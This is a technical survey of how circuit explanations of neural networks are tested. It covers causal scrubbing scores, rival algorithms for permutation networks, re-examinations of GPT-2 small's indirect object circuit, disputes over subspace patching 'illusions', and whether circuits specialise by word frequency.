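The claim that heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information from head 0.0 recovered 88%. As a control, the researchers sent those two heads the output of head 0.0 on a random string, and the score fell only to 84%. So head 0.0 matters, but most of the 88% does not depend on the information it carries.

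Testing head 2.1 position by position was much stricter, because each position could take its vector from a different string. If each of 40 vectors had a 2% chance of carrying a stray sign of imbalance, 55% of the combinations would contain at least one. The scrubbed network did classify far too many balanced strings as unbalanced. One reason was that head 0.0 also attends a little to earlier positions, so its output isn't exactly $p_i$. Correcting the proportion to include this attention raised the score from 77% to 84%.

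The researchers also made the claim about head 2.1 more specific by saying which earlier components supplied its input at each position. This should have made the test harder, but the score rose from 77% to 84%, even without the corrected proportion, because taking those components' outputs from separate strings diluted the stray signs of imbalance. The researchers rejected this improvement because the more specific claim also allows all the outputs to come from the same string, and that swap gives 77%. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary choose among the permitted swaps so that an explanation can't benefit from a lucky choice.

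### Worse than a constant guess

About 26% of the strings were balanced. A model that ignored its input and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of 0.57, less than half the combined explanation's loss of 1.22. On the researchers' scale, this constant guess would recover about 87%. Both versions of the position-by-position claim also score below that, and the original 88% is barely above it.

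Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warned about this baseline problem. The network is extremely confident, and shuffling makes it wrong 39% of the time, so the zero point is a loss of 4.30.

The researchers acknowledged that they should have included this comparison, but argued that the explanation was still meaningful. Scrubbing introduces errors while keeping much of the network's confidence, so overconfidence raises the scrubbed network's loss but not that of a constant guess. They expected that rescaling the scrubbed network's confidence would make it much better than a constant guess. The accuracy figures support their argument, since the scrubbed network is right 82% of the time and always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time. Giving each of the scrubbed network's answers a confidence of 82% would lower its loss to 0.47, which is better than the constant guess's 0.57, though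 not by much. So the detailed explanation captures something real, but "72% recovered" makes it sound far more complete than it is.

One of the method's developers later wrote of such scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean", and proposed judging explanations by their uses, such as finding inputs that fool the network. The developer also came to think that faithful explanations of realistic models were unachievable, and regretted working on them. Another researcher replied that causal scrubbing had been useful on small models and that an explanation of how networks do modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

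### Why a wrong feature can score well

The original count test scored 88% even though it was wrong about what heads 1.0 and 2.0 detect. The researchers could not have known from that score to look at the opening parenthesis.

The reason is that most strings that agree on the claimed feature also agree on the true one. Suppose a component detects feature A, but the explanation says B. Each feature is present in half of the inputs, and they agree on 95% of them. The test picks a replacement input with the same value of B. The replacement also has the same value of A if the two features agree on both inputs or disagree on both:

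$$0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$$

A completely random swap would preserve A 50% of the time. If the loss rises in proportion to the number of swaps that change A, the wrong explanation recovers (0.905 − 0.5)/0.5 = 81%. With 99% agreement it recovers 96%, and with perfect agreement no swap can reveal the mistake. The remedy is to add inputs on which the features differ, as with the two names and two places earlier, but someone has to think of the rival feature first because causal scrubbing can use only the inputs it is given.

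### Two algorithms for combining permutations

The rival explanation can be hard to think of, as a dispute about much simpler networks shows. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer and no attention to combine permutations. A permutation of five objects is one of the 120 ways to rearrange them. Given permutations *a* and *b*, the network has to output *ab*, the result of applying *b* and then *a*.

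Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network represents each permutation as a matrix ρ, multiplies the matrices in its hidden layer, and gives each candidate answer *c* a logit proportional to

$$\text{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big),$$

where tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, and $c^{-1}$ undoes *c*. With ordinary permutation matrices, the trace counts the objects that end up back where they started. All five do so only if *c* is the right answer. (The networks mainly use a four-dimensional version, whose trace is always one lower.)

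Four kinds of evidence supported the proposed algorithm. The predicted traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The input and output weights consisted almost entirely of entries from the relevant matrices. The hidden layer appeared to contain the product ρ(*ab*). Performance was destroyed by ablating what the algorithm uses but was not harmed by ablating the rest.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and found a different algorithm. Each hidden neuron adds a number that depends on *a* to one that depends on *b*, then sets negative sums to zero. They noticed that these numbers take only a few values, which correspond to cosets. A coset is a set of permutations such as "all those that send object 1 to place 5".

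One kind of neuron tests whether *ab* sends object 1 to place 5. The five places have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neuron takes the value of the place where *b* sends object 1 and subtracts the value of the place from which *a* moves an object to place 5. If these are the same place, *ab* sends object 1 to place 5 and the result is zero, so a positive result rules this out. There are 25 such combinations of object and place, and together they identify every permutation.

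This algorithm explains the logits equally well, because the trace counts the objects that *ab* and *c* send to the same place, which is also the number of these cosets that contain both *ab* and *c*. The ablations also fit both algorithms. Stander and colleagues could not find the matrix multiplication in the hidden layer, except for a one-dimensional case that tracks whether a permutation is odd or even. Failing to find it is weak evidence on its own, as with a failed probe, but the matrix algorithm also gives no reason to expect neurons to be constant on cosets. In 126 of 128 networks, removing the neurons that did not fit the coset pattern left accuracy unchanged.

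### Interventions that fitted too many explanations

When Stander and colleagues then exchanged the networks' weights for *a* and *b*, accuracy fell to 1%. It fell to zero when they reversed the sign of one set of weights, but stayed at 100% when they reversed both. The hidden layer normally sets negative sums to zero. When they made it take the absolute value instead, the loss fell from about 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻¹². They counted this last result as evidence against the matrix algorithm, which had given no reason to expect it.

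In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) ran the same interventions on a network that adds numbers modulo 53 and got similar results. Because 53 is prime, this task has no useful cosets, so the network cannot be using the coset algorithm.

The absolute value improves performance for a reason that has little to do with cosets. For any number *x*,

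$$\max(0, x) = \frac{x + |x|}{2}.$$

In Wu and colleagues' account of the permutation networks, the *x*/2 terms cancel across neurons, so replacing ReLU with |*x*| only doubles what remains. Doubling the logits roughly squares a loss this small. The interventions could have refuted the coset explanation, but their results did little to support it over other explanations.

### Compact proofs

Wu and colleagues found that both earlier explanations described single neurons correctly but not how they work together. In the example above, the coset explanation does not specify the five numbers or require different neurons to use the same ones. In many networks, though, all the neurons in a circuit use the same numbers.

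This makes it possible to prove that an idealized version of the circuit works. Write $n_k$ for the number assigned to place *k*. Each active neuron lowers the logits of the candidates it rules out, so a candidate *c* receives a total penalty proportional to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \max\big(0,\; n_{a^{-1}(c(i))} - n_{b(i)}\big).$$

If *c* = *ab*, every difference is zero and so is the penalty. For any other *c*, the two terms take the same five values in different orders. The differences then add up to zero but are not all zero, so at least one is positive, and the right answer therefore always has the lowest penalty.

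A real network only approximates this circuit. To test how well the explanation fits, Wu and colleagues used compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a guaranteed minimum accuracy with less computation than trying every input. Their program works as follows:

1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate by how much its logit for the right answer exceeds every other.
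3. Calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealized ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than this limit. The real network must get them right.

The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, because a bad explanation only makes the limit in step 3 too large to prove anything.

Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 networks that combine permutations of five objects. Checking all 14,400 inputs took 2.20 seconds per network and gave an average accuracy of 100%. Checking their own explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks, but it guaranteed nothing for roughly half. Many of the failures had an identifiable cause, such as neurons that did not share the same numbers. The coset explanation guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network.

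### What was refuted

The 0% result undermines Stander and colleagues' claim to have completely reverse-engineered the networks, but it does not refute the coset explanation. Wu and colleagues had to make worst-case assumptions about everything the explanation left unspecified, and they say that some of these assumptions may have been too pessimistic.

Most of what Chughtai and colleagues observed is also still correct. The weights come from the matrices they identified, and Wu and colleagues proved that weights with both this property and the coset pattern are exactly the kind that their own explanation describes. The claim that the hidden layer multiplies the matrices did not hold up. Stander and colleagues could not find this step, and Wu and colleagues' circuit gets the right answer without it. However, that circuit is verified for only about half of the networks. The others have the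 same matrix entries and coset pattern in their weights, but how they combine their neurons is still not fully understood.

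## What a faithfulness score shows: the indirect object circuit re-examined

Researchers have tested few circuits in language models as strictly as a compact proof would. They usually ablate everything outside the circuit, measure how much of the behaviour remains, and call the result the circuit's faithfulness. The most closely studied case is GPT-2 small's circuit for completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues call this task indirect object identification, since Mary is the indirect object of "gave". They reported that their circuit achieves 87% of the full model's performance.

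### The proposed circuit

On their account, the model finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that appears twice, and outputs the one that remains. They assign these steps to 26 attention heads in seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Writes at | What it supposedly passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | The word before was "John" |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | John appeared before, and where |
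| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | The same, found by way of "went" |
| S-Inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | Which name and position to avoid |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | The name "Mary" |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | A lower logit for the names they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | "to" | Mostly names, once the Name Movers are gone |

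Wang and colleagues found the other groups much as they had found the Name Mover Heads. They worked backwards from the logits with path patching and guessed each group's function from attention maps. They tested only some of these guesses with further experiments.

They tested the copying claim by calculating from the weights what a Name Mover Head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the head's top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

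The S-Inhibition Heads raise a question of access. They steer the Name Movers away from the first "John" but attend mainly to the second, so some earlier head must have brought information about the first "John" there. To find out what information, Wang and colleagues replaced the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that differed in the repeated name, its earlier position, or both. The model's logit difference changed as follows:

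| Repeated name in the replacement | Original position | Swapped position |
|---|---|---|
| Same name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Name and position information both matter, but position matters more. Replacing the outputs of the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads with outputs for a different position had at least 88% of the effect of the same replacement in the S-Inhibition Heads. Changing the name but not the position had less than 8% of the effect. These experiments test the information itself and are the best evidence in the study.

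How the early heads obtain the position is less certain. Wang and colleagues used attention maps to separate Duplicate Token Heads from Induction Heads, then checked both groups' attention on random tokens. They ran out of time to check whether the Duplicate Token Heads really copy positions, and did not investigate how the Induction Heads produce a position signal when such heads normally copy the next token. They labelled heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 "fuzzy" because their attention was so diffuse. They also left every MLP layer running. Removing the MLP layers after the first lowers the model's logit difference to −1.1, so the 26 heads cannot do the task alone.

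### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let *F(M)* be the model's average logit difference, and *F(C)* the same average after mean-ablating every head outside the circuit *C*. Wang and colleagues took the means over sentences with three different names, so the ablation removes information about which name repeats but keeps other information, such as that a name should come next.

A circuit $C$ is faithful to a model $M$ if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. Here the difference was 0.46, or 13% of the model's value of 3.56, so the circuit recovers 87% of that value. A faithful circuit can still omit a working part, such as one of the two components in an OR circuit, and the score does not show what information any head passes on.

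Completeness requires the circuit and the model to remain alike after the same damage. For every set *K* of heads in the circuit,

$$|F(M \setminus K) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

should be small. If a circuit contains only one of two redundant heads, ablating that head stops the circuit but not the model, which exposes the omission. But 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues had to sample. Random sets and whole groups gave small gaps. A search that deliberately looked for large gaps found one of 3.09, nearly the model's entire logit difference. The circuit therefore lacks something important, but the sets that showed this mixed heads from several groups and gave little hint of what is missing.

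Minimality requires every head *v* in the circuit to make a difference after the ablation of some set *K*:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))| \text{ is large for some } K.$$

All 26 heads passed, though some changed the result by little more than 1% of the original logit difference. The test also doesn't check whether a head's label is right.

A comparison in the same study shows that faithfulness alone establishes little. A circuit with only 13 of the heads, none of them negative or backup heads, had a gap of 0.1, which made it more faithful than the full 26-head circuit. As in the docstring circuit, omissions can offset one another. Ablating the two Negative Name Mover Heads raises the full circuit's logit difference to 4.07, above the model's, while leaving out helpful heads lowers it. The smaller circuit did worse on completeness when Wang and colleagues ablated random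 sets of heads or whole groups of them.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) applied stricter versions of the three criteria in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, and the circuit failed all of them. It did not match the model closely enough on individual sentences, the rest of the network still carried information relevant to the task, and about 20% of the circuit's connections could be removed with little loss of faithfulness. The last failure is less damaging than it sounds, because their minimality test removes one connection at a time and so counts redundant parts as unnecessary, whereas the original definition counts them as necessary.

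### Where the 87% came from

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recalculated the score with small changes to the method. One change was only to the arithmetic. If $d_M(x)$ and $d_C(x)$ are the model's and the circuit's logit differences on sentence *x*, there are two ways to compute a percentage:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[d_C(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[d_M(x)]} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d_C(x)}{d_M(x)}\right].$$

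Wang and colleagues used the first, which averages before taking the ratio. The second gives a substantially higher figure. An invented example with three sentences shows what can go wrong with both:

| Sentence | Model | Circuit | Error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | −3 | 50% |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | −2 | 60% |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | +5 | 600% |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 0 | 237% |

The ratio of the averages is 100%, although the circuit's average absolute error is 3.3. The average of the ratios is 237%, mostly because the model was nearly undecided on the third sentence. If its logit difference there had been 0.01, that sentence's ratio would have been 60,000%. Miller and colleagues found individual sentences with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The second formula is therefore no better as a summary, but the spread it reveals is real. The circuit matches the model on average but misses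 on many individual sentences.

More seriously, the original test did not isolate the circuit in the published diagram. The diagram specifies connections between heads, but Wang and colleagues ablated whole heads. That left every connection among the 26 heads open, including ones the diagram omits, such as those from the Previous Token Heads straight to the Name Movers. When Miller and colleagues kept only the stated connections at the stated positions, the median score rose well above 100%. This is worse than 87%, because a circuit does not reproduce the model if it favors "Mary" much more strongly than the model does.

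Other choices also moved the score:

- Replacing outputs with those from a single sentence gave lower scores than replacing them with means, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads.
- Sentences that introduce John before Mary scored higher than sentences that introduce Mary first.
- Computing the means from more sentences raised the score. About four were enough to reproduce the published 87%, perhaps because a mean over so few names still pushes the model towards particular wrong answers.

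Name order also affects the scores of circuits found by software. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found on sentences with Mary first scored −0.12 on those sentences and 0.20 on sentences with John first. A circuit found on sentences with John first scored −0.25 and 0.12, respectively. These are poor circuits, so they provide little evidence about the mechanism, but name order evidently affects how hard the test is.

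Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of sentences does not determine a single best circuit, because the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They demonstrate this on a tiny transformer with hand-built weights that computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only positions, which are the same for every input. The circuit needs this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the positional information, but not under resampling, which preserves it. Earlier researchers had defined the correct circuit by zero ablation but searched for it by resampling, and their three search methods seemed to fail. All three found the circuit perfectly when the definition and the search used the same kind of ablation, applied to connections.

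This is a good reason to report the ablation along with the score, but it does not excuse every discrepancy. If a circuit explanation specifies connections, it should be tested on those connections.

### When both names repeat

The stated algorithm should fail if both names appear twice, because discarding the repeated names leaves none. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting sentences such as "Mary had a good day". The model's logit difference fell to 1.23, and the wrong name had the higher logit 23% of the time. In a control with an extra mention of John instead of Mary, the error rate was 0.4%. This result only partly confirms the circuit's prediction, since the right name still had the higher logit in 77% of cases.

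Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit as well as the model on such sentences. They measured these logit differences:

| Mentions of "Mary" | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

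The circuit did better than the model when it should have failed, because of the way the researchers ablated the network. In the original sentences only John repeats, so they kept the Duplicate Token Heads' input from the second "John" and mean-ablated their input from everywhere else. When Mary repeats too, the ablated network can still detect only John's repetition. The full model has to work out which repeated name to suppress, but the researchers' choice of positions has already settled this for the circuit. Nainani and colleagues call this effect "S2 Hacking", after the label for the second mention of the subject.

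In the full model, head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the circuit it gives "John" more than twice as much.

Nainani and colleagues then repeated the path patching on the new sentences and found only the same 26 heads. The original circuit had 110 connections. Adding 10 from the second "Mary" brought its logit difference to 77% of the model's, and on the longer sentences, adding another 10 for the third "Mary" brought it to 79%. This is evidence that the heads do a more general job than the original sentences showed.

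It still doesn't explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. Nainani and colleagues suggest that head 2.2 favours whichever name came first, which fits their finding that the model does better when Mary is introduced first. But the evidence for head 2.2's part in the choice is mostly its attention map, so this hypothesis still needs to be tested with an intervention.

### Searching for the worst cases

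Average scores can also hide failures on the original kind of sentence. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) paired 1,000 sentences with 1,000 replacement sentences and looked for the pairs on which the circuit and the model disagree most. They measured disagreement by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

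Over the million pairs, the average was 5.15 and the maximum 14.64. In the worst case, the model completed "Sean gave a basketball to" with "Tiffany", the other person in the sentence, while the circuit's top prediction was "them". The replacement sentences could differ in place and object as well as names, which is fair in principle because place and object have no role in the explanation. However, the measure covers the whole vocabulary, and Wang and colleagues never claimed that their circuit explains why the next word should be a name rather than "them".

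With the place and object held fixed, the average fell to 0.59, but the maximum was still 8.83. In one of these cases, Stephen and Jacob are at a house, and "Jacob gave a necklace to" should continue with "Stephen". The model predicted this correctly, but the circuit predicted "Jacob" with high confidence. The replacement sentence also mentioned a Jacob, so part of this failure may be an artefact of resampling.

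Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspected that components outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic, but they did not identify any such components. Their data also contained only eight objects.

### Sentences the model gets wrong

A circuit explanation of a model should also account for the model's mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* in September 2026. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 test sentences. They ran several circuits on those 884 sentences and on 10,000 that the model got right, and counted how often each circuit chose the same name as the model. In their results, a faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit has the same average logit difference as the model, and 0 means that it does no better than a fully ablated network.

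| Circuit | Ablation | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 26 heads | Mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Original, 26 heads | Resampling | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC, 402 connections | Mean | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | Mean | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 connections | Mean | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

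The last three are automatic methods. The researchers had them match the model's probabilities, including where the model was wrong, but the methods still missed most of its errors.

Under mean ablation, the original circuit agrees with the model on about 98.8% of all sentences. A rule that always gave the correct name would agree on 99.1%. High agreement on a task that the model nearly always gets right is therefore weak evidence that a circuit works the way the model does. Under resampling, the circuit agrees with the model more often when the model is wrong, but this is not much of an improvement, because the circuit also makes many mistakes that the model doesn't.

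The circuit may fail to reproduce the model's errors because they are near-ties, which any small disturbance could reverse. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing the errors with correct answers that were equally close to ties. The original circuit still agreed with 94.9% of those correct answers but only 14.8% of the errors. Giving errors half the total weight during an ACDC search raised agreement on them from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

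The pattern does not always hold. On the docstring task, a circuit found with EAP-IG reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers under mean ablation. In some tests on multiple-choice science questions, much of the gap disappeared after matching for how undecided the model was.

### What the missing heads were doing

Zhang and colleagues then searched for heads to add to the original circuit. Their extension lets 63 more head outputs through at particular positions. They tested it on 26,000 new sentences, 225 of which the model got wrong. On those 225, the circuit's agreement with the model rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while on the rest it fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random extensions of the same kind reached between 17% and 41% agreement on the errors. Biasing the circuit towards the repeated name reached only 20%, so the added heads supply information about which sentences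 the model gets wrong.

Some of that information concerns the object. In "Courtney gave a bone to", the extended circuit reproduces the model's wrong answer, "Courtney". Zhang and colleagues replaced what the added heads read at the object's position with what they would have read from "snack". This restored the correct name in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. When they also held fixed the outputs of the S-Inhibition Heads, which were already in the original circuit, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Much of the object's influence therefore passes through those heads. These results support the suspicion that objects matter but do not show which property of the object is responsible.

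The other mechanism involves the keys at the correct name, which Wang and colleagues had guessed they could ignore. In the extended circuit, five first-layer heads write at the correct name and change the keys that the Name Movers read there. Putting only these changed keys into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. The keys carry no information about which name repeats, but they can affect how strongly the Name Movers attend to "Mary". Wang and colleagues could still find the main route to correct answers while ignoring the keys, but their circuit left out a cause of the errors.

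### What survives

In fairness to the original account, Wang and colleagues disclosed many of its weaknesses. They reported that their completeness search failed, that they had not examined the MLP layers and that checks on early heads were missing. They also tried sentences with both names repeated. Their aim was to explain how GPT-2 small succeeds, not why it fails in fewer than 1% of cases. An explanation short enough to understand has to leave out minor influences.

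Later work largely supports the original choice of heads. Shi and colleagues found that the circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Nainani and colleagues found that the model also uses these heads on sentences that the original study had not used to find them. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) still uses the published groups as its reference, although it describes head 10.7, a Negative Name Mover, as a copy-suppression head. The problems with the 87% figure don't affect the experiments on names and positions, which remain strong evidence for what the S-Inhibition Heads pass on.

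The three-step algorithm has held up less well. It cannot choose between two repeated names, which the model usually does correctly, and it gives the object no role, even though the object sometimes causes the model to make errors. Zhang and colleagues' extension does not provide a better algorithm. It still misses a quarter of the errors, and its 63 additions are a list of heads and positions, most of which nobody has explained.

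## Whether passing the tests singles out one explanation

Passing the tests is not enough to show that a circuit is the mechanism the model uses. The intervention may have created the effect it measured, several different-looking circuits may be versions of one mechanism, or an incompatible explanation may pass the same tests. Researchers have found examples of each.

### A patch that creates its own effect

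Researchers often suspect that a fact occupies just one direction of a component's vector, so they patch only that direction. To patch from input A into input B along a direction **v** of length one, they change how far B's vector extends along **v** and leave the rest alone:

$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the direction automatically by adjusting **v** until the patch changes the output as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can succeed along a direction the model does not use.

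Their smallest example is a network that copies a number *x*. Its hidden layer holds three values, and its output is a weighted sum of them:

$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The value $h_1$ carries the number, but the output ignores it. The output would respond strongly to $h_2$, but $h_2$ is always zero. All the work is done through $h_3$. Patching from input 5 into input 1 has these effects:

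| Direction patched | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ mixed, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the difference of 4 in $h_1$ makes the patch add 2 to both $h_1$ and $h_2$. The output counts $h_2$ twice, so the output rises from 1 to 5. The patch has used information in $h_1$, which has no effect on the output, to change $h_2$, which normally carries no information. A researcher who saw only the output would conclude that the mixed direction carries *x*, although in a normal run *x* reaches the output through $h_3$.

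Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the task with two names. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the S-Inhibition Heads, which write a position signal, and the Name Mover Heads, which read it. Wang and colleagues had not found this MLP to matter, but DAS found a direction in the activations of its 3,072 hidden neurons that seemed to carry the order of the names.

The MLP layer's output matrix reduces those 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden vector affect nothing. The researchers split the direction into the part that the output matrix reads and the part it ignores, then patched each. They did the same for a direction in the residual stream after layer 8, counting a part as read if the three Name Mover Heads' queries respond to it. The figures are reductions in the logit difference, where 100% removes the preference for the correct name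 and more than 100% reverses it:

| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that is read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the ignored part | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect disappears without the ignored part. Patching the whole vector, which transfers all the layer's information about name order, slightly strengthens the correct answer. The residual stream direction behaves as a direction that really carries the information should. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP layer's weights with random numbers and still found a direction there, with an even stronger effect.

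Similar patches made GPT-2 XL complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Each patch corresponds to a small edit to the layer's weights, which may explain why earlier researchers could edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group developed DAS, reject the label "illusion". They regard these effects as ordinary facts about information spread over many neurons. (This is not the Wu who studied permutation networks.)

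One of its arguments is that the test for illusions also rejects $h_3$, the obviously correct direction. The output weights the hidden values by (0, 2, 1). The part of $h_3$'s direction that lies along these weights, its readable part, is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. But the patching formula requires a vector of length one. Rescaling the readable part to that length changes the hidden values to (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output to 5, so $h_3$ passes. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the problem worse, which is incorrect here. The example has a different flaw. The mixed direction has the same readable part after rescaling and therefore passes too, so the test cannot distinguish the two directions in a network with a single output.

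Their more serious argument is that the description depends on the choice of coordinates. Let $g_1 = (h_1 + h_2)/\sqrt{2}$, which is the mixed direction, and $g_2 = (h_2 - h_1)/\sqrt{2}$. Then

$$y = \sqrt{2}\,g_1 + \sqrt{2}\,g_2 + h_3 = x - x + x.$$

In these coordinates the mixed direction does carry *x* to the output, but $g_2$ cancels it, and the patch changes the mixed direction without changing $g_2$. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the distinction is artificial in the toy network. They answer that in GPT-2 the same change of coordinates would have to combine an MLP layer's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model. They also think it implausible that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components contains a pair of signals that exactly cancel. The experiment with random weights supports them, since training cannot have put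 such a pair there.

The two groups also disagree about how strong the effect in GPT-2 is. The MLP patch reversed the model's choice in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues consider a failure to find anything. They point out that moving a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to one signal, and that three with an effect of this size would reverse the choice. The objection is stronger for factual recall, because each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts and might not work for others.

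Geiger, one of the objectors, also co-wrote the published version of the original paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). That version keeps the word "illusion" but adds that the effect seems strongest when the direction is overfitted to a small dataset. It recommends checking more than the final output and patching at bottlenecks such as the residual stream, where no information can bypass the patch at that position. Whatever the effect is called, the whole-vector patch is good evidence that this MLP layer does not pass on the order of the names in normal runs.

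### Circuits that differ but do the same thing

Automatic searches often return different circuits for different kinds of input, which might suggest that the model has several mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this by varying how common the words were while keeping the task the same.

The task was to copy a word. Each model was given five random words, a target word, ten other random words, and then the first five again, and had to predict the target. In four conditions, all the words in a text came from a single frequency band. In the fifth, words were sampled from all four bands according to their frequency. The researchers used ACDC, which replaces the value of each connection with one from a corrupted text and removes the connection if the output barely changes. They ran three searches for each combination of the five conditions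 and five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

Most of the variation in which connections the circuits kept came from repeating the search, though the circuits looked specialized. In Pythia-1.4B, the largest model, circuits for rare words kept 3.2% of the model's connections and those for the most common words kept 2.5%. Two circuits from different bands shared on average 37% of the connections found in either, compared with 39% for two circuits from the same band.

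Performance differed much less. On average, Pythia-1.4B's circuits were 88% accurate on their own condition and 86% on the others, and the gap was two or three percentage points in every model. One asymmetry was larger. Circuits for more common words were 72% accurate on rarer words, while circuits for rarer words were 92% accurate on more common ones, probably because the rare-word circuits were larger.

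The share of the circuits' accuracy recovered by connections that appeared in all five conditions ranged from 71% in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. Connections that appeared in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. This larger set also contained most of the heads that behave like induction heads, including all 25 in Pythia-1.4B that attend to the answer.

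Bayat Makou and colleagues also added each condition's own connections to the smaller core. In Pythia-1.4B, the added connections raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the condition they came from and 73 on the others. The researchers describe these connections as found in only one condition, but in every model the gain equals the accuracy gap between the core and the full circuits. The test may therefore have included connections that several conditions share, which would be expected to transfer. The accuracy of whole circuits on other conditions is safer evidence.

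In another test, which did not depend on the circuits, the researchers swapped residual stream vectors at the last position between texts from different bands. Models with at least 160 million parameters then predicted the other text's target at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both texts came from the same band.

### Scoring connections or whole components

A circuit's score depends on which connections the test leaves intact. Suppose a circuit includes one connection from a head to a later MLP layer. Edge-level scoring keeps that connection and replaces the head's other outgoing connections. Source-level scoring keeps all the head's outgoing connections because at least one of them is in the circuit.

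Source-level scoring raised the accuracy of the core shared by all five conditions by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest, where it rose from about 12% to about 97%. So a set of connections that can barely do the task looked almost complete. Keeping whole heads lowered the score of Wang and colleagues' circuit, so leaving extra connections open can distort a score in either direction.

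### Could the comparison have found a real difference?

Finding no specialization means little if the method could not have detected it. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the text indicated whether to copy a word from the text or to ignore the text and use a memorized table.

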